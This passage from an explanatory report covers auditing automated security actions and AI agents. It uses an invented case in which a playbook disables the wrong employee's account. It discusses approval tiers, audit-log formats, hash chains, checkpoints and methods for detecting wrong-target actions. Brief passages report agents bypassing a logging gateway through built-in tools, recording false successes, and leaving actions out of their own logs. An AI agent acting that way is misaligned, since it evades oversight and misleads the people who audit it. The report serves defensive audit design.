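The Permit's hash covers the request body but not the web address, method or headers. This is a serious gap for account actions, because web interfaces often put the account ID in the address. The body might then contain only `accountEnabled = false`, and its hash would be the same for Stephen and Steven. Munoz suggests an optional signature over the whole request for deployments that need one, but the reference software does not yet implement it.

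In the July version of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) published by the IETF (2026), a click in the agent's own window is not enough to authorize an action. The agent must then get approval from the authorization server, the separate system that grants access, which can, for example, ask the user to confirm on a phone. The draft also recommends transaction tokens, short-lived credentials for a single transaction that stop working if someone changes its details. The draft's example is a changed payment amount, but changing an account ID could also void a token that included it.

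All these mechanisms protect against a change after approval. If the playbook has already chosen 9e02 and a hurried analyst approves it, the hashes still match and Steven loses his access. Showing 7c41 on the same screen gives the analyst a chance to notice the mismatch, but a program can compare the two IDs more reliably.

### Approval tiers

Requiring approval for every action would be slow, and Errico warns that people who face too many requests start to approve them automatically. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, May 2026), a design for banks and other regulated companies, therefore divides actions into three tiers.

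| Tier | Kinds of action | What has to exist before the action proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversible information gathering, such as sorting alerts, writing summaries and looking up known threats | Nothing; the agent acts alone |
| 2 | Medium-impact actions, actions that depend on the agent's confidence, reversible containment and draft notices to regulators | An analyst's countersignature |
| 3 | Severe cases, actions that are hard to reverse, and actions that affect customers, bind the company legally or contain a threat with side effects | Explicit approval by a named person, with a recorded justification |

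The main agent assigns the tier based on the kind of action, the severity of the case, its own confidence and whether the action is reversible. The audit log stores the tier and the reasons for it. In the paper's example, an agent finds a suspicious email requesting a €184,000 transfer. The severity is medium, the confidence is 0.71 and both proposed actions are reversible, so the case goes to tier 2.

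Disabling an employee's account could fall into either of the upper tiers. An administrator can re-enable the account, which suggests tier 2, but the employee cannot work in the meantime, a side effect that suggests tier 3. A company that adopts the scheme would have to settle such cases in writing, or the agent's choice of tier might vary from one alert to the next.

The agent's confidence is also a poor guide to whether the target is right. The model in the Morgan case could have been highly confident with good reason, because the mistake came later, in the lookup. An action should therefore go to a person whenever the alert's ID and the resolved ID differ, whatever the confidence score. The scheme does not require this, nor does it require the countersignature or the named approval to include the target's permanent ID.

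Fatouros and colleagues have not yet tested the design. They plan to test the agent on scenarios whose correct tiers are known, and it must reach a macro-F1 score of at least 0.9. This score combines missed and mistaken assignments for each tier, then averages over the tiers, so an agent could pass and still assign some serious actions to too low a tier.

### What current formats hold

A reviewer of the Morgan case would need the model's original recommendation, the target's resolved identity and a verified outcome. None of the formats below requires all three.

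| Format | Status | Recommendation | Target's resolved identity | Verified outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errico's AARM receipt | Specification by an independent researcher, February 2026 | The tool call and its context; no field for the model's own words | Only if the call's parameters contain it | No; the result of execution and any error |
| Kasselman and colleagues' audit minimum | IETF draft, now replaced by draft-ietf-wimse-aims | The action requested | Only if the "resource" field contains the account | No |
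| Sharif's Agent Audit Trail | IETF draft by an individual, version 01; expires 19 February 2027 | As a hash | As a hash, within the parameters | No; a status such as "success" |
| Munoz's Permit and Closure Record | IETF draft by an individual, version 01; expires 19 January 2027 | The action that the system authorized | No separate field; the request hash may cover it | No; a hash of the request sent, and a closing status |
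| Fatouros and colleagues' finding and audit log | Untested research design, May 2026 | Yes, with evidence, confidence and model version | Only in the arguments of tool calls | No; the status describes the finding |
| OCSF's AI profile | Part of OCSF since version 1.8.0, March 2026 | Details of the model and the exchange | Depends on the event that the profile extends | Depends on the event that the profile extends |

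An individual's Internet-Draft has no official standing, and drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them. The draft by Kuehlewind and Birkholz had a stated expiry date of 19 November 2026. Kasselman and colleagues' draft has gone further, because the IETF's WIMSE working group, which works on identity for software, adopted it. The group's own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced it by September and may change its fields. The July version required each audit event to record at least:

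- the authenticated agent;
- the "delegated subject", meaning the user or system for whom the agent acts, if there is one;
- the resource or tool that the agent accessed;
- the action requested and the authorization decision;
- the time and a correlation identifier;
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision;
- any later withdrawal of access or other remedy, with its cause.

Munoz wrote the Permit to meet this list, but the reference software leaves the delegated subject empty.

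#### Identity usually means the actor

Several of these formats use words that a reviewer could mistake for the target. The delegated subject in the list above would be the analyst, not Steven Morgan. The subject of a Permit is the agent. An AARM receipt has a detailed identity section, but it covers the person, the service account, the agent and their permissions. Errico defines an action as:

a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts)

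Here t is the tool, op the operation, p the parameters, id the acting identities, ctx the context and ts the time. Steven's object ID would appear only in p, with no indication of how the playbook chose it. The context can include accounts mentioned earlier in the session, so a receipt might also contain 7c41, but the specification does not require anyone to compare it with Steven's ID.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the path that authority takes, from a person through agents to a tool, from the path that information takes through documents, messages and tool outputs. This distinction helps explain the gap, because most of the formats above mainly record authority. In the Morgan case, the playbook was authorized to disable accounts. The error arose in the path of information, where 7c41 became "S. Morgan",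 which then became 9e02.

#### Hashes in place of contents

To protect privacy, Sharif's draft forbids storing raw inputs and outputs in the log. Records hold hashes instead, and a company that needs the originals has to store them in a separate system and link them by record ID. A reviewer with only the hashes could still test a guess about the target by rebuilding the command with 7c41 and again with 9e02, hashing both versions and checking which hash matches the one in the log.

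This works only if the reviewer can reproduce every other value in the command exactly. The hash also gives limited privacy, because anyone with the list of accounts could try them all. The model's original sentence is much harder to guess, so the company would need a stored copy to recover the words "S. Morgan".

#### Outcome usually means a status

Errico distinguishes a tool's output, such as a success message, from its effect on the outside system. But the receipt requires only the execution result, which may be the same success message. A Closure Record can prove which request the software sent, but not what the directory did with it.

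Sharif's format adds another meaning of "success". For actions that change something outside a system classed as high-risk under EU law, it requires one record before the action, and another is expected afterward. "Success" means that the agent had permission to proceed in the first record, but that the action completed as intended in the second. A reviewer who searches for "success" without checking the `record_phase` field could count permissions as completed actions.

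#### OCSF

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a shared format that lets security tools read each other's logs. According to AWS, version 1.8.0 added a profile, or set of optional fields, for AI operations. lmodel's *AiOperationProfile*, a third-party copy of the schema, lists two fields in the profile, one describing the model and the other describing the exchange with it, including the session and protocol. The profile applies to events about APIs, data stores and running processes. NuGet's *Ocsf.Schema 1.9.0*, a code package, covers a later version of the framework.

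The profile can show that a model took part in an event, but it has no field for the target that the model proposed. OWASP, a software security organisation, has extended OCSF for agents. In its sample event, the actor field contains the agent and the operation is "tools/call", which would be the same for disabling an account and reading a file.

A company can still use one of these formats for the fields it covers, especially if its other tools already read that format. The company would have to add the original recommendation, the candidates, both account IDs and the later readings, or keep them in a linked record.

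### The complete Morgan record

The record below joins the stages of the Morgan case. It leaves out details already in the separate records, such as the prompt version and search settings. The correlation ID, event numbers and other new details are invented.

```
correlation ID:  c-81f3

e1  ALERT                parent: none
    reference:           A-20418, received 10:14:07 UTC
    account in alert:    ...7c41 (Stephen Morgan)

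e2  RECOMMENDATION       parent: e1
    account in alert:    ...7c41
    original output:     "Disable S. Morgan. New mail rule after
                         sign-in from unknown device."
    completed:           10:14:31 UTC

e3  RESOLUTION           parent: e2
    account in alert:    ...7c41
    candidates:          ...9e02, ...7c41
    resolved identity:   ...9e02 (Steven Morgan)
    same account:        NO (not checked before execution)

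e4  APPROVAL             parent: e3
    approved by:         no person; policy auto-disable, version 3
    approved action:     disable_user
    approved target:     any account

e5  EXECUTION            parent: e4
    account in alert:    ...7c41
    command:             disable ...9e02
    acting identity:     svc-playbook
    directory's own ID:  r-6620
    sent and answered:   10:14:33 UTC
    reported status:     success

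e6  OUTCOME              parent: e5
    read at:             10:15:03 UTC, by svc-verify
    ...9e02:             disabled
    ...7c41:             enabled, sessions not revoked
    verified outcome:    account in alert not contained;
                         another account disabled
```

The approval entry shows a weakness that the separate records did not. No person approved the action, and the policy that authorized it allowed disabling any account. If the approval had been bound to 7c41, it could not have authorized a command against 9e02.

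### Comparing the target with the alert

The playbook had both IDs within its reach before it sent the command, so a simple rule could have stopped it. Let A be the set of permanent IDs that the alert lists as compromised, and T the set of IDs that the command would change. Let E be any further IDs that an analyst has added to the case, with evidence. The playbook may run the command only if:

T is not empty, and T ⊆ A ∪ E

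The symbol ⊆ means that every ID in T must also be in A or E. In the Morgan case, T contains 9e02, A contains only 7c41 and E is empty. The condition fails, so the playbook stops before Steven loses his access.

The rule needs IDs of the same type. If the alert contains a Windows security identifier and the command uses an Entra object ID, the playbook has to convert one into the other, and it should stop if it cannot. It should also stop if the alert contains only a name, because A is then empty. The check has to use the ID in the finished command, because a later step could change an ID that passed an earlier check.

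An approximate comparison would be a poor substitute. Errico suggests measuring how far an agent has drifted from its original request. A model turns the request r and the action a into lists of numbers, and software computes the distance between them:

d = 1 − cosine(r, a)

The distance between the two texts is small when their meanings are similar. A large distance might expose an agent that was asked to prepare for a meeting and started opening confidential strategy files. But the distance between "Stephen Morgan's account is compromised" and "disable Steven Morgan's account" would probably be small, even if they refer to different accounts. Comparing the object IDs would show whether the accounts are the same.

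The rule fails when the alert contains the wrong account. Suppose the suspicious activity came from the laptop FIN-LT-0417 and the original log entry held only the laptop's name. To add an account to the alert, the SIEM looked up the laptop's owner in the company's inventory. Steven had passed the laptop to Stephen a week earlier, but the inventory still listed Steven, so the alert contains Steven's account, 9e02.

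The model now recommends disabling 9e02, and the playbook does not need to search for a name. A and T both contain 9e02, so the rule allows the command. An approver would see two matching IDs, and a hash of the action and target would match too. The checks on the outcome would also pass, because they rely on the alert too, but the attacker would still be signed in as Stephen.

Catching this error requires evidence that does not depend on the inventory. The directory's sign-in log might show that 7c41 was signed in on the laptop at the time, and the playbook could require the target to appear there as well as in the alert. The record should also include the original log entry, the lookup that added 9e02 and the date someone last updated the inventory entry. If no log shows which account was in use, an analyst has to find out who had the laptop, perhaps by phoning both men.

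## Who writes the record and whether it is complete

The joined Morgan record exposes the mistake because it shows the resolved identity, 9e02, next to the correct one, 7c41. But the company that ran the playbook also keeps most of that record. If an engineer later changed the resolved identity to 7c41, a reviewer would conclude that the playbook had picked the right account. Hash chains, signatures and outside checkpoints can expose this kind of edit, but they can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it or that the software logged everything it did.

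### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain is a log in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, builds the log of a gateway for AI agents' tool calls in this way. If xₙ is the content of entry n and H is the hash function SHA-256, the entry's own hash is:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, xₙ)

Entry 1 uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash. Here are three entries from the Morgan case, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

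| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model recommended disabling "S. Morgan" | 0000 | a3f1 |
| 2 | Playbook resolved the name to 9e02 | a3f1 | 5d08 |
| 3 | Directory accepted the command to disable 9e02 | 5d08 | c964 |

If the engineer changes 9e02 to 7c41 in entry 2, a program that recomputes the hash gets a new value, say e71b, instead of the stored 5d08. If the engineer also replaces 5d08 with e71b, entry 2 no longer matches entry 3, which still holds 5d08 as its previous hash. Deleting entry 2 leaves a similar mismatch and a gap in the numbering.

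To hide the edit completely, the engineer has to recompute every hash from entry 2 onwards. A computer can do this almost instantly, and the new chain is as valid as the old one. Removing the last entry is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 still match and neither refers to a third. Muruaga (2026) notes in *Bounded Agents* that nobody can tell from the chain alone whether entries have been removed from the end.

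### Signatures and checkpoints

A digital signature is a code computed from an entry with a private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the logging software signs each entry, an engineer without the private key cannot produce a valid replacement. But if the engineer's team holds the key, the team can rewrite the chain and sign it again.

Kodathala's gateway authenticates users' messages with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create and check an authentication code. Anyone who can check a code can also forge one, so HMAC gives an outside auditor weaker evidence than a digital signature.

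A checkpoint is a copy of the latest hash that the company gives to someone outside its control. Suppose an auditor receives "entry 3, c964" at 10:15. If the engineer later rewrites entry 2, the third hash will no longer be c964, and if the engineer removes entry 3, the chain will be too short. Kodathala suggests placing checkpoints in storage that prevents changes or in a public transparency log.

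Entries written since the last checkpoint remain exposed to tampering. In a company with 1,000 automated actions a day and hourly checkpoints, someone could rewrite the records of about 42 actions just before the next checkpoint.

| Protection | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | The entries match the hashes stored with them | Someone may have recomputed the chain or cut off its end |
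| Signature | The holder of the key signed this exact content | The holder may have signed a false entry or a new version |
| Outside checkpoint | The chain up to that entry is the one that existed when the outside party received the hash | Edits made before the checkpoint, and all entries after it |

### False entries and missing entries

None of these protections checks whether an entry matches what happened. If the playbook logged "resolved to 7c41" but sent 9e02 to the directory, the entry would be false from the start, yet the chain would verify and the signature would be valid.

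An action that the software never logged leaves no gap in the sequence numbers, because they count entries, not actions. If the playbook disabled ten accounts after entry 3 without logging them, the next action it logged would still be entry 4. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected 28 omissions and fabrications into an agent's records. The hash chain kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

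*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats protection against tampering as one of five things an audit needs. The record must also contain the actions in enough detail to reconstruct them, their context (such as retries and approvals), the facts needed to check each policy, and the chain of responsibility. The paper grades tamper protection on four levels (none, append-only storage, hash chains and signatures), and a log at the top level can still fail the other four requirements.

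In their framework, an action checked against a policy is compliant, in violation, or undecidable from the record. They prove that if a policy depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, the result is always "undecidable", however many events the log holds. For example, checking a policy that the playbook may disable only accounts listed in the alert requires the alert's object ID, so ten thousand signed entries reading "disable user: success" would not be enough.

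A missing entry is similarly ambiguous. If a log contains no approval, a reviewer can't tell whether nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that software may need to mark the start and end of each phase. The Morgan record avoids this problem for approvals because it includes an explicit "no person".

Investigators can reconstruct only some of what is missing from a record. Nian and colleagues describe a method that plants statistical signals in the text each agent generates, so that an investigator can tell which agent wrote which passage, but it could not recover an object ID that nobody had recorded. With all the agents' names removed, the method attributed about 21 to 24% of the text correctly, against at most about 4% for other methods.

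### What makes a claim checkable

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, extends this framework from single actions to claims about many actions, such as "a person approves every external email". For a claim to be auditable, someone must specify four things before the check begins:

- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records needed to settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
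- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The company in the Morgan example might claim that its automation disables only compromised accounts. That claim names no policy, period or record. An auditable version could be: "Every account that the playbook disabled in Entra ID in November was either listed in the alert or added to the case by an analyst, as version 2 of the containment policy requires." The company would name three records: the SIEM's alerts, the case system's additions and the directory's changes. The new claim is narrower because it doesn't assert that the accounts were compromised, which no one could determine from those records if the alert itself was wrong.

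Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy:

- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- Supported: there is evidence that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and each action met the policy.
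- Undecidable: neither of these holds. The auditor then names the missing record.

One wrong action is enough to contradict a claim, but supporting the claim requires evidence about every action. Zhao adapts this approach from financial auditing, where auditors distinguish between whether the recorded events happened and whether the books include every event.

### One email claim, five states of evidence

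Zhao describes an invented firm whose AI agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says that a person approves every external email. The auditable version of this claim covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, which are checked against version 3 of policy P-7.

P-7 requires a permission, or grant, from the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient. The auditor uses three records, each written by a different system: the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

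In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step but also lets the agent send email to any domain. The auditor cannot tell whether the March claim is true, because a configuration shows what the agent could do but doesn't record what it sent.

State B adds the logs for one email, tx-19. The agent's log lists a grant, and the authorization server recorded a person's approval of that grant at 10:02:11. The recipient and attachment hash are the same in both records. The gateway recorded a matching delivery four seconds later. This email met P-7, but establishing the claim requires the same evidence for every other email in March.

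State C concerns tx-23, an email the agent sent to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window but no grant. The gateway recorded the delivery, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant that covers it. These records contradict the March claim. They show that the approval required by P-7 did not exist, but not that the user never meant to send the email.

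For tx-31, in state D, the agent's log again names no grant, and it has no correlation ID. The firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The lost log may have recorded a grant, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. The auditor should not report a violation, but should report the lost log as a separate failure.

In state E, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that it didn't log, someone may have removed the entry and rebuilt the chain, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, and the verdict on it stays undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent it.

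Tx-23 alone contradicts the claim about March. Even without Tx-23, the claim would be unsupported until the auditor matched every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant.

Nobody has tested the method, so the case shows how the rules work but not how reliably people apply them. Zhao proposes testing it by planting known violations in complete records, deleting some of the evidence, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

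### Why the agent's own log is not enough

Zhao proves that a log written only by the party under audit cannot support a claim about every action. The proof rests on a simple model with these assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. It may leave actions out but never invents any.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party cannot alter or forge those records.
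- If the independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's owner gave it.
- A sound rule answers "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

Let R(w) be the records that an auditor reads in a possible history w. Suppose that two histories, w₁ and w₂, have the same records:

R(w₁) = R(w₂)

If histories w₁ and w₂ contain the same records, but a claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂, a sound rule must return "undecidable" for both. The rule's answer depends only on the records, so it is the same for both histories, and either of the other answers would be wrong for one of them.

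Suppose the playbook's log contains two disabled accounts, both listed in their alerts. In w₁, the playbook disabled only those two. In w₂, it also disabled Steven Morgan's account, 9e02, and left that out of its log. An auditor who reads only this log can't distinguish the two histories, so no sound rule can return "supported". Signing the log or sending a checkpoint to an outsider doesn't help, since both protect only the entries the playbook wrote. The auditor could distinguish the histories by reading the directory's log, which contains a third change in w₂.

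From this argument Zhao derives three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent's actions:

1. Coverage: the evidence must rule out an unrecorded action that broke the policy. An auditor can get such evidence by comparing the agent's log with an independent record in both directions.
2. Authorization: if the policy requires a person to approve an action and its details, an independent record must show that approval with those details. A confirmation that only the agent logged isn't enough.
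3. Completeness: the auditor must test whether the log is complete separately from whether anyone has altered it.

The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. An agent that can send email without using the gateway could formally meet them and still send unrecorded messages. Kodathala saw a similar bypass while testing two agent programs. When their built-in tools were left on, the model used those for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

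Some of the assumptions may fail during an attack. An attacker who has taken over an analyst's account can approve actions under the analyst's name, so an accurate record of the approval would not show what the analyst decided. Faulty software may also log actions that never happened. This possibility makes the agent's log less conclusive, because more histories fit the same entries. An auditor therefore should not treat a claim as contradicted by an action that appears only in the agent's log.

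The most important assumption is that the independent writer is accurate. If the directory failed to log the change to 9e02, its log would fit w₁ again and the auditor could wrongly answer "supported".

### The directory's own log

For an automated action on an account, the obvious independent writer is the directory that holds the account. Microsoft states that the system generates the entries in Entra ID's audit log and that they "can't be changed or deleted". The company's playbook and its operators therefore cannot rewrite them. For the Morgan case, part of the entry might look like this, with invented values:

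```
activity:         disable account
initiatedBy:      svc-playbook
targetResources:  ...9e02
status:           success
```

Microsoft defines `initiatedBy` as the user or application that started the activity, and `targetResources` as what the activity changed. The directory entry shows that the playbook's service account disabled account 9e02. It can't show that 9e02 was the wrong account, because the directory never received the alert.

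The auditor therefore also needs a trustworthy copy of the alert. If the playbook's operators can edit alerts, they could add 9e02 to this one afterwards, and the action would appear to comply with the policy. The SIEM could prevent this by sending a checkpoint of its alert log to an outside party before the playbook runs.

Comparing the playbook's log with the directory's can reveal two kinds of mismatch. An action that appears only in the playbook's log may be a failed command or a false entry. A change that appears only in the directory's log may be one the playbook made but didn't record, or the work of another program using the same service account, as in Zhao's state E. Giving each playbook its own account would remove much of that uncertainty.

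Active Directory's log is less independent, because the company keeps it on its own servers. When someone disables an account, Windows records event 4725, which identifies that account. But the Defender component described earlier changes accounts using the server's local system account, which has extensive control over the machine that keeps the log. The company can reduce the risk of tampering by immediately copying each event to a system that neither the component nor the playbook's team can change.

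A directory's log covers only that directory. If one action suspends a person's accounts in Entra ID and Okta and isolates their laptop, the auditor needs a record from each system. The tool that isolated the laptop may write the only record of the isolation. Office network logs could provide independent evidence that the laptop's traffic stopped.

### Storing the evidence before the action runs

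An independent record lets an auditor find an unlogged action afterwards. Muruaga's design is meant to prevent unlogged actions by placing a gateway between the agent and its tools. Before the gateway allows an action, it writes the action, its parameters, the acting identity, the policy version and the decision to an append-only store. If it can't reach the store, it blocks the action.

If the gateway writes each record before sending the command, every action that goes through it will have a record, provided that the gateway, the store and the keys are trustworthy. The store may also contain records of actions that never happened, because the gateway can crash after writing a record but before sending the command.

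The outcome therefore needs a later entry. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, can write separate audit events when a request arrives and when the response is complete. A security playbook could do the same and also check and record the account's state.

Muruaga also states that the design doesn't check whether a permitted action is the right one. If the playbook is allowed to disable any account, the gateway will record the command against 9e02 and let it through. Steven would still lose his access, though the record would help a reviewer later.

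Under normal conditions, the delay is small. Muruaga measured 0.24 milliseconds or less for 99% of authorization checks, though this excludes writing to a remote store. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds, including a network request, for a different gateway that checks actions in advance and keeps signed, hash-chained records. Neither delay matters much compared with the 128-second QNET response.

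Requiring a record of every request can stop a system from working when the log store is unavailable. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* describes this behavior in Vault, a product that stores passwords and keys. Vault doesn't respond to a request unless at least one of its audit devices, the components that write its log, can record it. HashiCorp recommends using several devices so that Vault can continue if one returns an error. But if any device hangs without returning an error, every request waits until that device recovers. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* gives a network outage as one possible cause.

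Suppose each device returns errors 0.1% of the time and hangs another 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. With two devices, both would return errors only about 0.0001% of the time, but at least one would hang about 0.2% of the time. A time limit on each write would let the software treat a hanging device as a failed one.

Even in Vault, some requests never go through the audit system. HashiCorp lists them, and they include the requests that seal and unseal the vault. A company that claims to log every action should publish a similar list.

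A playbook that refuses to act without a record can help an attacker. If someone has taken over Stephen Morgan's account and can also disrupt the log store, they can stop the playbook from disabling that account. If the playbook instead continued without a record, the same disruption would let the attacker hide misuse of the playbook.

A company could reduce the conflict by having the playbook write to a second store on a separate network when the main one fails. If both stores are down, the playbook could still be allowed to take a few reversible actions, such as disabling an account whose object ID is in the alert. The directory would keep its own log of the change, but the company could lose the model's recommendation and the details of the lookup. The playbook should therefore refuse any action that depends on a name search until it can store a record again.

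## Finding wrong-target actions in logs that report success

In the Morgan mistake, the entry for disabling 9e02 looks like the entry for any other successful action, even in a complete log that nobody has altered. A security team therefore has to search for errors of this kind.

### Why error rates and dashboards miss them

Suppose a company runs 1,000 automated actions a day, of which 10 return an error and 2 hit the wrong target. A dashboard that counts completed runs shows 99% success, with both wrong-target actions among the 990 successes. A playbook that takes the first match when it looks up a name can even raise the success rate, because it never stops when the name is ambiguous.

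Each component carried out its request. The lookup returned an account that matched "S. Morgan", and the directory disabled the account named in the command. The log records the account that the command reached, but has no field for the account that the action should have reached.

Checking the result won't reveal a wrong target if the check takes its target from the command, as the first postcondition in the Morgan record did. *Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, an example runbook for security teams, judges whether an isolation succeeded partly by whether "EDR confirms host is isolated". EDR (endpoint detection and response) is the software that monitors and isolates computers. The runbook also includes an attempt to connect to the isolated computer, which should fail. Both checks would pass even if the wrong computer had been isolated.

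A familiar name on the screen can also mislead an agent. In one task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, an agent recorded a success after seeing the label "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" in a report. It had created the wrong type of customer record, which lost it 10 of the task's 33 points. Yu and colleagues describe an agent that searched for an incident using the wrong ID format, found nothing and created a new incident. The tool call succeeded, but the agent did not update the existing incident as it should have.

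### Comparing the alert's ID with the target's

The cheapest method is to compare object IDs in past records, as a playbook should do before it acts. For each action in the past month, a program takes the IDs in the alert and the IDs that the command changed, then sorts the action into one of four groups:

- The IDs match.
- They differ, but an analyst had added the target to the case with evidence.
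- They differ, and nothing in the case explains why.
- The program cannot compare them, for example because the alert contains only a name.

The third group needs immediate review, and the fourth is easy to overlook. If 300 of 1,000 alerts contain only a name, a report of "no mismatches" covers only the other 700.

This method covers every action with comparable IDs, but it misses cases where the alert itself contains the wrong account, as in the example of the laptop that Steven had passed to Stephen, where both IDs were 9e02. Finding such cases requires evidence from outside the alert, such as what the attacker, the analysts or the locked-out employee did next.

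### Threat activity that continues

After a wrong-target action, the attacker still has access. A program can watch the account in the alert for new sign-ins, new mail rules or a repeat of the same alert. It should also watch the device and addresses in the original log entry. In the laptop example, further suspicious activity would appear on the laptop, not on 9e02.

Continued activity does not always mean that the playbook hit the wrong target. The state of the suspected account helps to separate the possible causes:

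| State of Stephen's account, 7c41 | Likely explanation for continued activity |
|---|---|
| Never disabled | The action hit another account, or the command failed |
| Disabled, and activity stops within about an hour | An access token that had not yet expired |
| Disabled, then enabled again | A directory synchronisation or a person reversed the action |
| Disabled throughout, but activity continues for longer | An application session that the directory cannot end, or a second compromised account |

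The reviewer needs the account's state over time, which a list of actions may not provide. Microsoft notes that Defender's Action center logs past actions but does not show their current status. A separate view marks a containment policy as "Inactive" once someone has released the user.

This method depends on the attacker doing something visible. An attacker who notices the investigation and waits a week will leave nothing to find during that week.

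### Retract-and-reorder, a measure from hospitals

Hospitals have a similar problem. Clinicians who order drugs and tests through software sometimes place an order for the wrong patient. The software accepts it because the patient exists and the order is valid. Researchers find many of these errors by looking at what the clinician does next.

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, tested a measure called retract-and-reorder. It flags this sequence:

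1. A clinician places an order for a patient.
2. The same clinician cancels it within 10 minutes.
3. The same clinician places the order for a different patient within the next 10 minutes.

Researchers validated the measure by telephoning clinicians shortly after the software flagged their orders. Of 223 flagged events, 170 (76.2%, 95% confidence interval 70.6 to 81.9%) were wrong-patient orders. Adelman and colleagues then applied the measure to four hospitals' records for 2009 and estimated that clinicians placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient. Columbia University's *Our Impact* gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders.

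The second order matters because most cancellations have causes other than a wrong patient. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) report in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that clinicians in one health system placed 21.4 million orders in 2018 and cancelled 385,965 of them within 30 minutes. Of those cancellations, 11,537, or about 3%, fitted the wrong-patient pattern. A security team that counted all reversed actions might likewise find mostly false alarms and changes of plan.

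Adelman and colleagues also used the measure in a randomised trial of two safeguards, covering 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group had to click to confirm an alert showing the patient's name, gender and age. This reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% compared with clinicians who had no safeguard. Another group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before ordering, which reduced the odds by 40%.

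Typing may also work better than clicking for security approvals, but only if the analyst takes the ID from the alert. An analyst who copied 9e02 from the proposed command would confirm the error. If the analyst instead typed the last four characters of the ID shown in the alert, the software could compare them with the command.

A reliable count can also show that a sensible-looking safeguard has little effect. US guidance recommended that hospital software let clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. According to Spector and colleagues, in a trial with 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders, that limit led to no fewer wrong-patient orders than letting clinicians open four records at once.

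### Adapting the measure to security actions

No published study appears to have applied retract-and-reorder to security actions. An adapted version could look for an account x that a playbook disabled at time t₀ and someone re-enabled at t₁, and a different account y that someone disabled at t₂. The query would flag the case if:

t₁ − t₀ ≤ W₁, |t₂ − t₁| ≤ W₂ and t₂ > t₀

W₁ and W₂ are time limits. The two accounts should also belong to the same case or have similar names, since otherwise the query would pair unrelated incidents.

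The formula uses the absolute difference |t₂ − t₁| because the two steps of a correction may come in either order. An analyst who discovers the Morgan mistake should disable Stephen's account before restoring Steven's. Suppose the playbook disables 9e02 at 10:14, and the analyst disables 7c41 at 10:52 and re-enables 9e02 at 10:55. A query that requires the reversal to come first would miss this case, and so would the hospitals' 10-minute limit.

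A team would have to choose the time limits from its own data. Using a related measure for orders with the wrong dosing frequency, Spector and colleagues extended the limits from 5 minutes for cancelling and 2 for reordering to 30 and 10, and the number of flagged events rose from 5,643 to 13,186. The share that interviews confirmed as errors fell only from 90% to 86%.

The query should leave out planned releases, such as the timed end of a Defender isolation.

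The hospitals' 76% is weak evidence of how accurate the adapted query would be. Their query excludes computer-generated orders, whereas a playbook generates every action of interest here. It also requires the same clinician to make and correct the error, but in a SOC an analyst corrects an error made by a playbook. Spector and colleagues list corrections by a different clinician as future work.

The causes also differ. In the interviews, interruptions accounted for 80.6% of the wrong-patient orders, a cause that doesn't apply to automated playbooks. Similar names may cause errors in both settings, though. One neonatal unit replaced names such as "Babygirl Jackson" with names that included the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson". The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%, according to Columbia University. Although this was a before-and-after comparison in a single 50-bed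 unit, it is a reason for a company to try giving its computers names that are harder to confuse than `FIN-LT-0417` and `FIN-LT-0471`.

#### What reversals leave out

Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, reviewed 15 papers and noted that these studies cover only errors staff caught before harm occurred. If nobody notices an error, nobody cancels the order. Similarly, if a playbook disables a service account that runs one job a month, it may be weeks before anyone restores the account, and by then the reversal falls outside any reasonable time limit.

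The adapted query would also miss a half-finished correction. A help-desk worker might re-enable Steven's account without knowing about the alert, while Stephen's account stays open to the attacker. The team should therefore list reversals with no second action separately, though many will be ordinary false alarms. Some actions leave nothing to reverse. If a playbook ends Steven's sessions by mistake, he simply signs in again.

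### Complaints from people locked out

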